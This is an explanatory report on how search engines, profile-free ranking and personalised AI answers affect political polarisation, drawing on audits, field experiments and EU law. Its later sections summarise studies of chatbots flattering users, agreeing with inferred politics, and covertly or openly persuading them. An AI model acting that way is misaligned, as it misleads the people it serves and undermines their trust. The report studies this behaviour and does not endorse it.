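Switching search engines changes political results far more than turning off user profiling does, because engines rank political pages very differently. The effect of switching on polarisation depends on which pages the new engine ranks at the top and on who switches.

### Engines with no user history still disagree

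For *How search engines disseminate information about COVID-19*, Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2020) had 200 bots search for "coronavirus" in English, Russian and Chinese on 26 February 2020. The bots used Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo, the Russian engine Yandex and the Chinese engine Baidu. They searched simultaneously and cleared their browsers before each round, so the engines could not tailor results to earlier searches.

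The researchers compared about the first 50 results from each engine. Most pairs of engines were less than 25% similar on both the Jaccard index and RBO, and Google and DuckDuckGo had almost nothing in common. The one exception was DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, which both draw on Bing and shared nearly half of their results. The engines also differed in the kinds of source they returned. Health organisations supplied almost half of Bing's 20 most frequent English results but less than a quarter of Google's. Google tended towards government sites, such as those of city councils, Yahoo tended towards recent news, and Yandex included fringe sites of doubtful reliability.

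Results also varied by chance. On Google and Bing, identical bots got much the same top ten results but different ones further down. On DuckDuckGo, two identical bots using the Chrome browser got mostly the same links in a very different order, so its users did not all see the same list, even without profiling. The story was also new and changing fast, and results were steadier for established subjects such as "US elections".

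In *The Matter of Chance* (2021), the same team of Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa searched for "us elections", "donald trump", "joe biden" and "bernie sanders" during the 2020 primaries, again on six engines and without user histories. According to *Search engines in polarized media environment*, a later paper led by Makhortykh, Google showed much the same mix of sources for each candidate, mostly news outlets. Bing's mix varied more, and for some candidates it included more pages associated with their own campaigns. The bots had no histories, so Bing cannot have been matching these pages to each user's politics.

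In the toy model of opinions, a slanted list of results that everybody reads can still narrow the gap between two groups. If there are several slanted lists, each with its own readers, they can narrow the gap only if each list's readers are politically mixed.

### How often they show false claims

The engines differ most consistently in how they handle conspiracy theories. For *Where the Earth is flat and 9/11 is an inside job*, Urman, Makhortykh and colleagues (2021) sent six queries to five engines from California, Ohio and London in March and May 2021. Three queries named a theory ("flat earth", "new world order", "qanon") and three named a subject that attracts theories ("9/11", "illuminati", "george soros"). Two people then read all 375 pages from the first page of results and recorded whether each promoted or debunked a theory.

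Google returned almost no pages that promoted a conspiracy theory. Yandex returned the most, and Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo fell in between. In searches for "flat earth" and "illuminati", 25% to 50% of these three engines' results promoted the theory. Their results were similar, probably because Yahoo and DuckDuckGo rely partly on Bing. Urman and colleagues attribute Google's low share to its efforts to reduce misinformation, including instructions about conspiracy theories for the people who rate its results. These efforts don't depend on profiling users, so a profile-free engine could make them too.

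The claim that Donald Trump won the 2020 election is more relevant to polarisation than the claim that the Earth is flat, because belief in it divides the parties. In *Googling the Big Lie*, De León, Makhortykh and colleagues (2024) used 360 bots to run 11 queries about alleged fraud on the news pages of Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo on 13 March 2021. The researchers kept the 20 results that appeared most consistently for each query in each place, and three coders read them.

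| News results about the 2020 election | Google | Bing | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results examined | 745 | 462 | 734 |
| Results that mentioned the fraud claim | 496 | 216 | 370 |
| Of these, explained in detail why it was false | 48.0% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Said briefly that it was false or unproven | 35.1% | 44.9% | 37.6% |
| Repeated it without comment | 13.7% | 23.6% | 18.4% |
| Supported it | 3.2% | 6.5% | 12.4% |

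About one in 16 of all DuckDuckGo results supported the claim, compared with one in 47 on Google. DuckDuckGo's users still saw more than five articles rejecting the claim for each one supporting it. DuckDuckGo takes most of its ordinary links from Bing, but Bing does not fully explain the difference from Google, because DuckDuckGo's share of supporting results was also nearly twice Bing's. In California and Ohio, DuckDuckGo and Bing had fewer than 35% of their news sites in common.

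Slogans and insider phrases did not produce the worst results, although de León and colleagues had expected them to. "Stopthesteal" returned no supportive articles on any engine. The plain query "voter fraud 2020" returned the most on DuckDuckGo and Bing, and "dead votes 2020 elections" returned the most on Google. These results seem to contradict the "engineered famine" example, in which a distinctive phrase led to unreliable sites. But journalists had examined many of the specific allegations about the election by March 2021, so those phrases may no longer have been data voids.

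DuckDuckGo's results varied by location, but in the opposite direction to local political leanings. Among articles mainly about the fraud claim, nearly 40% of those shown in Democratic California supported it or left it unchallenged, compared with 30% in more conservative Ohio and 25% in Britain.

These audits covered a few days in 2021, and DuckDuckGo has since changed how it ranks news. They also measured exposure, so they don't show whether anyone clicked on the articles or believed them.

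### Which party's media the large engines favour

*Search engines in polarized media environment* audited 305,901 results from Google and Bing, collected between June and November 2024 by bots that deleted their cookies after every query. Roughly half of the news outlets in the results leaned left, while 15% to 35% leaned right, depending on the query. Fox News was the only right-leaning outlet among the ten that appeared most often.

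Compared with neutral queries, searches for Republican candidates raised the odds of seeing a right-leaning outlet by 49% to 66% in the ordinary results of both engines. In the daily searches around election day, Republican queries also cut the odds of seeing a left-leaning outlet on Google by 27%, an effect absent from the monthly searches. Location mattered little. Searches from Los Angeles did not return more left-leaning sources than those from Dallas, although Matter and Hodler had found a local tilt in 2020 with different queries.

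Google's news box was much less stable than the links below it. On 3 November, two days before the vote, left-leaning outlets were 13.5 points more likely to appear there for Democratic queries than for Republican ones. The next day they were 17.8 points less likely. Auditing a news box on a single day could therefore give the opposite result from auditing it a day later.

A majority of left-leaning outlets doesn't prove that the engines favoured Kamala Harris, because the researchers scored whole outlets rather than individual articles. They also suggest that engines may have ranked some right-leaning outlets lower, as unreliable, after their coverage of the 2020 election. Whatever the reason, a conservative who sees mostly left-leaning newspapers may look for another engine, so a ranking that is the same for everyone could itself divide people between engines by party.

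### DuckDuckGo and Russian disinformation

According to The Daily Dot, DuckDuckGo had become popular with some on the far right who believed that it took no part in censorship. On 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its founder and chief executive, Gabriel Weinberg, wrote on Twitter that the company had been ranking sites associated with Russian disinformation lower. It was also putting news and information boxes at the top of the page. Mediaite's *‘DuckDuckBye’* reported a revolt among conservatives.

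DuckDuckGo's users would have seen part of the change anyway. Microsoft had already announced that Bing would return links to RT and Sputnik, two Russian state outlets, only when someone clearly wanted to visit them, as BetaNews' *Is Microsoft to blame for DuckDuckGo 'censoring' Russian search results?* pointed out. DuckDuckGo had also paused its relationship with Yandex, according to Engadget's *DuckDuckGo will demote Russian propaganda in search results*.

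The critics objected that a company once advertising "unbiased" results was now deciding which news people should see. Weinberg replied that search engines work by ranking more relevant pages above less relevant ones. According to Desde Linux's *DuckDuckGo is downgrading sites that would be associated with Russian disinformation*, DuckDuckGo engineer Shane Osbourne explained that by "unbiased" the company meant that everyone gets the same results, whatever their personal information.

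Both sides had a point, because they meant different things by "neutral". Ranking RT lower for every user is fully consistent with non-personalised ranking, although it favours some sources over others, as any ranking does. The critics were right that people who choose an engine because it ignores their profile may also expect it to treat all publishers equally, and DuckDuckGo's advertising had done little to discourage that expectation.

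Under the general rule that DuckDuckGo now describes in *News Rankings*, it ranks a news site lower only if at least three independent organisations rate its journalistic standards as extremely low and none rates them as even somewhat robust. Signs of such low standards include hiding who owns the site, publishing stories without sources and working under heavy censorship. The company leaves these sites in the results and says they should still come first when someone searches for them by name. It says it does not judge whether a story is true.

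On a separate help page, DuckDuckGo denies that it censored results about the war and says that its detector for low-quality news happened to identify a few Russian state sites. That is hard to reconcile with Weinberg's announcement, which presented the change as a response to the invasion. The rule is better than a decision by one executive, since outsiders can check the ratings. But if the rating organisations find more very poor sites on one side of politics, the engine will rank more sites on that side lower, even though political leaning is not a factor in the rule.

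DuckDuckGo also let outside researchers measure the effects of such a change. The experiment in *It's the Algorithm* covered more than 463,000 results pages in ten countries and six languages. Each page came from a search about Russia or Ukraine and contained at least one link to a Russian state-affiliated outlet known for publishing false information. The researchers randomly assigned each page to a control version or one of nine changes, without collecting queries or anything that identified the user.

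People clicked on one of the state outlets on 5.84% of the unchanged pages. This fell to 2.90% when the engine moved the outlets well down the list, and a milder demotion cut clicks by nearly 30% from the original rate. People did not become significantly more likely to leave the page without clicking. Boxes that quoted Wikipedia or warned about Russian censorship had no significant effect on clicks to the state outlets. A row of related news stories at the top raised clicks on news links by 40% but didn't significantly reduce clicks on the state outlets.

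This experiment is the strongest evidence that a profile-free engine can change what its users read. The changes required no knowledge of anyone's politics and applied to whoever was searching. The experiment measured clicks but not what people believed afterwards, so its effect on factual polarisation is unknown. The effect on visits was also small in absolute terms, since only about three fewer people in every hundred who saw such a page clicked on a Russian state outlet.

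### How many people use these engines, and who they are

Google handles about 90% of the world's searches, according to the 2024 figures that Allcott and colleagues use. On American desktop computers, Google and Bing together account for 93%, leaving 7% for all other engines, including Yahoo and the profile-free ones. *It's the Algorithm* puts DuckDuckGo's traffic at nearly 100 million queries a day. Google said in 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, or roughly 14 billion a day, about 140 times DuckDuckGo's traffic.

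A search engine's share of searches doesn't show what share of people use it. Someone may use DuckDuckGo for medical questions and Google for everything else, and DuckDuckGo can't easily count such users because it stores no identifiers.

There is little good evidence on who uses these engines. Thompson (2022) reported in the *New York Times* article *Fed Up With Google, Conspiracy Theorists Turn to DuckDuckGo* that praise for the engine had become common among right-wing influencers who questioned Covid vaccines. The podcaster Joe Rogan told his listeners that he had to use DuckDuckGo to find cases of people dying from vaccine injuries. But praise from a few prominent fans is not evidence about the average user. According to the *Honolulu Star-Advertiser*'s reprint of the article, DuckDuckGo said its internal surveys showed a wide mix of political views among its users. The company has an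 interest in saying so and gave no figures in the article.

The *Times* also compared the top 20 results for more than 30 conspiracy theories and right-wing topics. For many of them, Bing and DuckDuckGo returned more untrustworthy sites than Google did, which agrees with the two academic audits. So a person who prefers DuckDuckGo because it shows things that Google doesn't may be right that the results differ.

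If such people make up a large part of the users, then choosing an engine does the work that Pariser feared a profile would do. The size of this effect depends on two differences, one in who uses the engine and the other in what it shows:

gap in exposure = (share of camp A on the engine − share of camp B) × (difference between its results and everyone else's)

Suppose that 10% of Republicans and 2% of Democrats used DuckDuckGo for news about the 2020 election, and the rest used Google. These percentages are invented and deliberately lopsided. In the 2021 audit, the share of articles supporting the fraud claim was 9.2 points higher on DuckDuckGo than on Google, so the average Republican would have seen a share about 0.7 points (0.08 × 9.2) higher than the average Democrat. This gap between the parties is small, but Republicans who used DuckDuckGo would have seen nearly four times as much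 support for the claim as those who used Google.

Selection also weakens simple comparisons between the users of different engines. If a survey found that DuckDuckGo's users were more extreme than Google's, or less extreme, it would not show whether the engine had changed their views or attracted people who already held them.

### Would more people switch if someone asked them?

The best evidence on switching comes from a field experiment by Allcott and colleagues, which used Bing as the alternative to Google. Bing also profiles its users, so the experiment did not directly test the effect of removing profiles, but it does show how attached people are to Google and what it takes to get them to switch. Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 American desktop users from an online survey panel and tracked their searches with a browser extension. Before the experiment, 96% of them did most of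 their searching on Google.

One group had to choose a default search engine and then got detailed help setting it. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group chose Bing, so inconvenience does not explain why the rest had stayed on Google. Most people asked once whether they want a different engine will say no.

Paying people to switch worked much better than simply asking them. The researchers offered another group of Google users a payment to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of those offered $10 switched. When the two weeks ended and the payments stopped, 33% of the switchers chose to keep Bing. That is about 19% of everyone who received the offer, or 16 times the share who switched when simply asked. Of those who actively chose to stay, two-thirds said that Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said that they had got used to it.

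The researchers offered a third group $10 to change their default to Bing for two days, and 81% accepted. Nobody asked them to choose again afterwards, and two months later 46% of those who had accepted were still using Bing. Of those who stayed, 38% said they preferred Bing, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or had been too lazy.

These results give advocates of profile-free search some hope, since many people who say they want Google are content with another search engine. DuckDuckGo might do better than Bing because it offers privacy, or worse because fewer people have heard of it. The participants were more educated and better off than American adults overall, and the study left out phones, where switching may be harder.

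The researchers also tested whether people would notice poor results. For some of the Google users paid $10 to use Bing, the extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary links. Participants rated these results as worse, but Bing's share of their searches fell by only 3.4 percentage points (standard error 2.9). The drop is not statistically significant, though the data are consistent with one of up to 9 points. People who had just accepted money to use Bing may have been unusually tolerant of poor results.

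If users really are that insensitive to result quality, an engine should lose few of them by leaving out the profile or mixing in a wider range of sources, since reversing the list lowers quality much more. But users also wouldn't leave merely because an engine's political results are weak, so a small engine would be under less pressure to improve them.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to model the American desktop market. Their model predicts that asking all Chrome users to choose a search engine when they first install the browser would raise Bing's share by 1.3 points. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise it by 39 points, but the model estimates that this would cost users $73 per person per year, because many would be stuck with an engine they like much less. Starting everyone on Bing and asking them to choose after they had tried it would take 15 points from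 Google and leave users about as well off as before.

### A right to results without profiling

European Union law tries to bring non-personalised ranking to the services people already use. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option not based on profiling for each of their recommender systems. The European Commission named Google Search and Bing among the services covered in April 2023.

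The Act's definition of a recommender system includes software that ranks information in response to a user's search, and Article 38 names search engines. The duty should therefore cover ordinary search results as well as suggested articles and videos. The Act takes its definition of "profiling" from the EU's data protection law, which defines it as the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their interests or behaviour.

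An option that meets this test can probably still use contextual signals such as language and rough location. It is less clear whether it can use searches made a few minutes earlier. Google treats these as context, but a regulator could argue that they reveal a person's interests just as an older history does.

Google's Personalized Recommendations setting and its "Try without" link give users the kind of option the article describes. Bing has the same duty to offer one, but no independent audit appears to have compared its results with and without profiling. Neither company seems to have published how many people choose the option.

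Probably few people turn off profiling. Article 38 requires companies to offer the option but lets them keep the personalised version as the default, so people have to look for the setting. Only 1.2% of Google users in Allcott's study switched engines, even though the researchers presented the choice to them directly. But turning off profiling is a smaller change than switching engines, since people keep the same results page and lose little relevance, so more of them might agree if Google asked directly.

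Since 2019, China's e-commerce law has required shopping sites to offer untailored search results alongside tailored ones, and regulations from 2022 similarly let people opt out of other recommendation algorithms. In the United States, senators introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act in 2019, which would have made large platforms offer a version that did not use hidden personal data, but Congress did not pass it.

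### The largest effect on a whole population

The average effect of non-personalised search on a population is roughly the share of people who switch to it multiplied by its average effect on those people.

The table assumes that removing profiles from search reduces each person's affective polarisation by either 0.03 or 0.01 standard deviations. The larger figure is generous, because it is about the smallest change that the Facebook and Instagram trial could have detected, and removing a profile from search changes much less than that trial did. The smaller figure is the guess for search used in the earlier calculation of how many people a trial would need.

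| Who uses search without profiles | Share of people | Effect if 0.01 each | Effect if 0.03 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google users who move when asked to choose | 1.2% | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| Everyone on American desktops outside Google and Bing | 7% | 0.0007 | 0.002 |
| Google users who keep the new engine after a paid trial | 19% | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Extra users if it became the default in every browser | 39% | 0.004 | 0.012 |
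| All Google users, if Google stopped using profiles | 90% | 0.009 | 0.027 |

The first four rows depend on people leaving Google, and the largest number in them is 0.012 standard deviations. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, a fall of 0.027 standard deviations corresponded to a gap in warmth between the parties about 1.5 points smaller on a 100-point scale. At that rate, making a profile-free engine the default in every browser would narrow the gap by about two-thirds of a point, even on the generous assumption. A choice screen would narrow it by about 0.02 points, which is too small for any survey to detect.

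The calculation treats market shares as shares of people and leaves out any influence that people who switch engines have on their friends. It also assumes that those who switch respond like everyone else. If they are mostly committed partisans, they may hardly respond at all.

A figure near 0.03 is possible only if Google itself stops using profiles for everyone, and people would then not have to move to an engine with weaker news results. The quality of those results matters more for factual polarisation than profiling does. On the evidence from 2021, an American who left Google for DuckDuckGo to read about the election gave up a small amount of personalisation, with no clear partisan direction, and got about four times the share of articles saying that the election had been stolen.

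## Do personalised AI answers change the question?

Personalised AI answers do change the question, because a user profile can change more in a written answer than in a list of links. The small effects estimated so far come mostly from audits of ranked lists. Google now puts AI-written text above those lists or in place of them, and since January 2026 it has let some users connect their email and photos to the AI that writes it. Nobody appears to have shown that Google's AI answers adapt to users' politics, but experiments with other chatbots suggest how they could.

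### One text in place of ten links

Google offers AI answers in two forms. AI Overviews are summaries on the ordinary results page, usually above the links. AI Mode is a separate interface where people can ask Google's Gemini model questions and follow-ups, as they would with a chatbot. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) describes how, with a list of links, Google chose what to show but users chose what to read and whom to trust. An overview instead gives users one text that has already combined the sources.

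A profile can therefore affect both the choice of sources and the wording. Two people could ask about immigration and get answers that cite the same five pages, but one answer might open with border security and the other with labour shortages. An audit that compared only the links would miss this difference.

Most of the strongly partisan sites that Matter and Hodler's bots visited had no chance of reaching Google's first page, which limits how far personalised links can favour one side. A language model doesn't have this limit, because it can write a partisan paragraph by picking the facts that suit one side from a mainstream article.

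In the toy model, one balanced list narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.80 to 0.72. If an AI gave each group answers that exactly matched its existing opinion, neither group would change its opinion and the gap would stay at 0.80 instead of narrowing.

### What people do when the answer comes first

For two weeks in early 2026, Agarwal and Sen tracked the browsing of 1,065 Americans who used Google on desktop computers (*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, 2026). A browser extension hid Google's AI overviews from a randomly chosen group and moved the other results up to fill the space. A second group saw Google as usual.

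Overviews appeared for about 42% of searches. In those searches, people clicked on an average of 0.61 ordinary links when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 when it did not, so the overviews cut clicks to other sites by 38%. They also made people 33% more likely to click on nothing. People searched just as often either way and were equally satisfied with the results.

The researchers sent a third group to AI Mode for every search. Many of these participants dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get around the change. Those who stayed clicked on far fewer outside links than the group using ordinary Google, but they may have been unusually fond of AI, so this result is only suggestive.

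Fewer clicks could reduce or increase polarisation. In the study of real Google users, the news that strong Republicans and strong Democrats opened differed more than the news Google had shown them. If an overview keeps both groups on the results page, they have less opportunity to choose different news. This helps only if both groups get the same overview, and only for reading that starts with a search.

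It also gives the overview more influence. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock results pages on four publicly debated topics, with or without an AI summary. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to its stance than people who saw none. As in Epstein's ranking experiments, a slant shown to everyone would push them all in the same direction.

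### What Google's Personal Intelligence can draw on

Google's Personal Intelligence system fits AI answers to a person's own data. Google introduced it to AI Mode in January 2026 for paying subscribers in the United States who chose to connect Gmail and Google Photos (*Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*). In July, Mistry and Araújo (2026) announced in *Connect more of your apps to Search* that Americans could also link other services they use.

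On 23 November, Stein (2026) announced the latest expansion, which connects AI Mode to Google Wallet, Google Drive and the Gemini app, in *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*. Only the Wallet connection started that day, and the other two were due within weeks, according to Schenck (2026) in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence*. Through Wallet, AI Mode can read about a person's spending but cannot move money. The new connections add to those with Gmail, Calendar and Photos, according to Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026).

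*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes how Google's system draws on a person's emails and photos, which hold far more text and images than the model can take in at once. The software searches them for whatever seems relevant to the question and gives the model only those pieces, a step Google calls "context packing". If someone asks for restaurants near their hotel on a coming trip, the system looks up the booking in their email and then their past reservations, to work out what they like.

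Google admits that the model sometimes relies too heavily on one inference about a person. The company calls this "tunnel vision", and it resembles a filter bubble. For example, someone who likes coffee shops might ask for a trip plan for Australia and get an itinerary built around coffee shops.

Users choose which apps to connect and can disconnect them at any time. Newsroom America reports that an icon below each tailored answer will soon show what personal context AI Mode used, and that users can correct it in the conversation, for example by writing that they are no longer vegetarian. A week after the November expansion, Google added a setting that lets people keep their search history without letting the company train AI on it (*We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History*, 2026).

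The opt-in covers the connected apps but not the ordinary Personalized Recommendations setting. Google says that under this setting, an AI answer might explain physics through tennis to a tennis fan. When Google introduced the setting, it carried over people's earlier choices, so personalisation stayed on for anyone who already had it on, according to an email quoted by Search Engine Roundtable. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Pushing AI Mode Users To Add Personal Intelligence*, reported pop-ups in AI Mode urging people to "supercharge" their searches by opting in.

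It is not known whether any of this affects answers on political topics. Google's published examples are about shopping, travel and money. Venkatachary writes that the model tries not to make unprompted assumptions about sensitive data such as health, but doesn't mention politics. The system separates general questions from personal ones, and a question about the minimum wage may well count as general.

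The connected data could still reveal more about someone's politics than clicks do. An inbox may hold a party's newsletters, and a payment record may include a donation. No independent audit of AI Mode appears to have compared political answers for people with different connected data. Such an audit would be hard to run because bots would need believable inboxes as well as browsing histories.

### Searching by chat before the systems had memories

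The first experiments tested only whether people search differently when they can talk to the engine. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked Americans to research universal health care, funding for sanctuary cities or student loan forgiveness, and then write a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine and others a chatbot running on GPT-4. Both drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral.

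In a second study, the researchers added chatbots that favoured or opposed the participant's existing view. These chatbots retrieved only neutral documents and documents from one side, and followed instructions to favour that side.

The first column of figures is the share of queries that leaned towards the person's own view minus the share that leaned against it. The essay column gives the same difference for sentences. The attitude column shows how far people moved towards their own side on a six-point scale. The last column shows how much more they agreed with a new article from their own side than with one from the other side, on a five-point scale.

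| System | People | Queries | Essay | Attitude | Agreement gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 40 | 1.5% | 35% | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Neutral chatbot | 75 | 15.6% | 35% | 0.00 | 1.84 |
| Chatbot on the person's side | 73 | 42.9% | 52% | 0.27 | 2.44 |
| Chatbot against the person | 75 | 12.3% | 16% | 0.08 | 1.51 |

People asked the neutral chatbot more one-sided questions than they asked web search, even though it treated everyone alike, and they wrote to it in longer, more opinionated sentences. One participant, asking about loan forgiveness, called American college "disgusting overpriced and greedy". The narrow search effect may therefore be stronger in conversation, and removing a profile would not prevent it. But the neutral chatbot did not change people's attitudes or the slant of their essays, so the extra one-sidedness showed up mainly in how they judged the articles afterwards.

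People whose chatbot took their side asked far more one-sided questions than those who used the neutral chatbot. They also moved slightly further towards their own side, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). They rated their chatbot's bias about the same as the neutral one's, but participants clearly noticed when a chatbot leaned against them. If that holds for commercial systems, users would be unlikely to complain about answers that favour their politics.

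Sharma and colleagues deliberately built the slant into the chatbot, so their study shows what a partisan chatbot could do, not what personalisation does by itself. They also reused the neutral group from the first study, so participants were not randomly assigned to a neutral or slanted chatbot. The comparison between the two slanted versions is therefore more reliable than comparisons with the neutral one.

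### When a chatbot can work out the user's politics

Later studies tested whether chatbots lean towards their users' views without being told to. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT information about invented users through its memory and custom instructions, then compared the answers. Their reasoning and vocabulary matched the politics that ChatGPT could infer for each user, even when the answers covered the same topics. The comparison was qualitative, and ChatGPT's answers also vary by chance.

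In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages each over two weeks, about whatever they liked. The researchers then asked two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, to explain a possible government policy on each of ten subjects, such as abortion and taxes. Each model did this once with the student's conversation and once without it. The students rated how close each explanation was to their own views on a scale from 1 to 4.

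The conversation made no significant difference to the ratings on average. They rose only when the model correctly inferred the student's views. GPT 4.1 Mini described the politics of 71% of students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. Explanations scored between a quarter and half a point higher when the description was very accurate than when the model could infer nothing.

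That is a modest tilt, and it comes from a small group of students who mostly talked about other things. The researchers did not measure whether it changed anyone's beliefs. They also did not have the students rate two explanations written without the conversation, which would have shown how much ratings differ by chance. Search audits use twin accounts to make this kind of check.

The researchers also tested flattery in personal advice, asking five models about ten conflicts from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Giving a model a summary of the student, similar to the memory in commercial chatbots, made it much more likely to find no fault with them. The rate rose from 30% without any context to 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by 33 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4. It did not change significantly for GPT 5.1, so memory does not necessarily make a model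 more agreeable. All these models have since been superseded, and the researchers did not test memory summaries on the political questions.

*OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots with memory, also found that their replies used more deferential and agreeing language, and that more sophisticated memory systems tended to over-personalise more. The language was similar for users with very different interests. This suggests memory can make a chatbot agreeable in general, without steering each political side in its own direction.

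However, training can teach a model to do that. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), researchers trained models on feedback from partisans. After training, the small open model Mistral-7B gave different answers to a user labelled a Democrat and a user labelled a Republican on about 19% to 24% of test questions. The shift in political direction was small, at 0.05 to 0.08 on the paper's measure. The paper also describes an alternative in which people on each side gather around different chatbots, whose answers drift apart as each learns from its own users. A single model that adapts to each user would avoid that split, but it could separate people in a way that is harder to see.

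### Whether chatbots change what people think

Chatbots can be persuasive when instructed to be. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked with AI models instructed to argue for a political position. On a scale of 0 to 100, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people's opinions 2.9 points further than a written message from the same model, making it 41% more persuasive. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

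*Tailored to you* (2026) reports that in this research, personalising arguments by demographic data or initial opinions had a small effect on persuasion compared with the choice of model, its training and its rhetorical strategy. An AI with no profile of the user could therefore be almost as persuasive as one with a profile, so removing profiles would offer little protection against a slanted AI.

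These experiments pay people to discuss politics, which most users rarely do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez and Nikolovski, 2026) reports a more realistic test with 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that secretly argued against their opinion on an economic policy, but only when the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and a third group used an ordinary one and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. After eight weeks, the secret persuasion had little effect.

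The trial tested a chatbot that opposed its users, so it does not directly show what one that agreed with them would do. But a flattering chatbot has the same limit, since it can reinforce a political opinion only if the person talks to it about politics.

The same persuasive power can correct false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* on conversations between GPT-4 Turbo and 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person explained their evidence, and the AI responded to it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. The AI tailored its replies to each person using only what they had just written, without a stored history.

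Evidence on how people feel about the other side is more preliminary. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), nearly 2,000 people talked with chatbots that presented themselves as Democrats or Republicans and either agreed or disagreed with them. In the study, conversations that defied people's expectations of a party reduced polarisation. About a quarter of participants misjudged whether their chatbot mostly agreed with them, which may have weakened the effect. A search engine's answers don't come from a member of either party, so the result may not carry over to search.

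*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared a version of GPT-5.1 that kept trying to win the argument with one that looked for common ground. It found that the effect on attitudes between groups depended on how the dialogue was designed.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes mixed evidence on chatbots and polarisation. People resist opposing arguments less when they come from a chatbot, which they see as less biased than a person, and there is early evidence that such arguments reduce hostility to the other side. But flattering chatbots endorse users' opinions almost 50% more often than other people do, and users trust and prefer them. A company that trains its model to please users therefore has a reason to give up some of the benefit of presenting opposing arguments.

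### What an engine without profiles can offer

DuckDuckGo offers two ways to avoid personalised AI answers. Duck.ai is an anonymous chat service, and a version of the search engine removes DuckDuckGo's AI features and filters out AI-generated images by default. The AI-free version otherwise works like the ordinary engine, so its users choose among links again.

The table shows what each option can use to shape a political answer.

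| Service | Stored profile | Recent activity | Wording of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Mode, apps connected | Search history, email, photos, spending | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Personalized Recommendations off | Saved items only | Recent searches and the conversation | Yes |
| Duck.ai | None | The current conversation | Yes |
| DuckDuckGo without AI | None | None | Yes, but only to choose links |

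An anonymous chatbot still has to read the conversation to reply, and a conversation can reveal as much as a profile. GPT 4.1 Mini guessed students' politics fairly accurately from one long chat alone. Someone who spends an evening arguing with Duck.ai about gun control gives the model plenty of evidence of their opinion, even though the company cannot tell who they are. The model could then shift its answers towards that opinion, as a personalised one would.

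The European Union's rule on results without profiling may not help here, because a company could treat the conversation as context rather than profiling, as Google does with recent searches. Users can do more for themselves by starting a new chat for each political question, which clears the earlier messages. They would still have to word the question neutrally, because in Leung and Urminsky's experiments a single slanted question to ChatGPT shifted people's beliefs.
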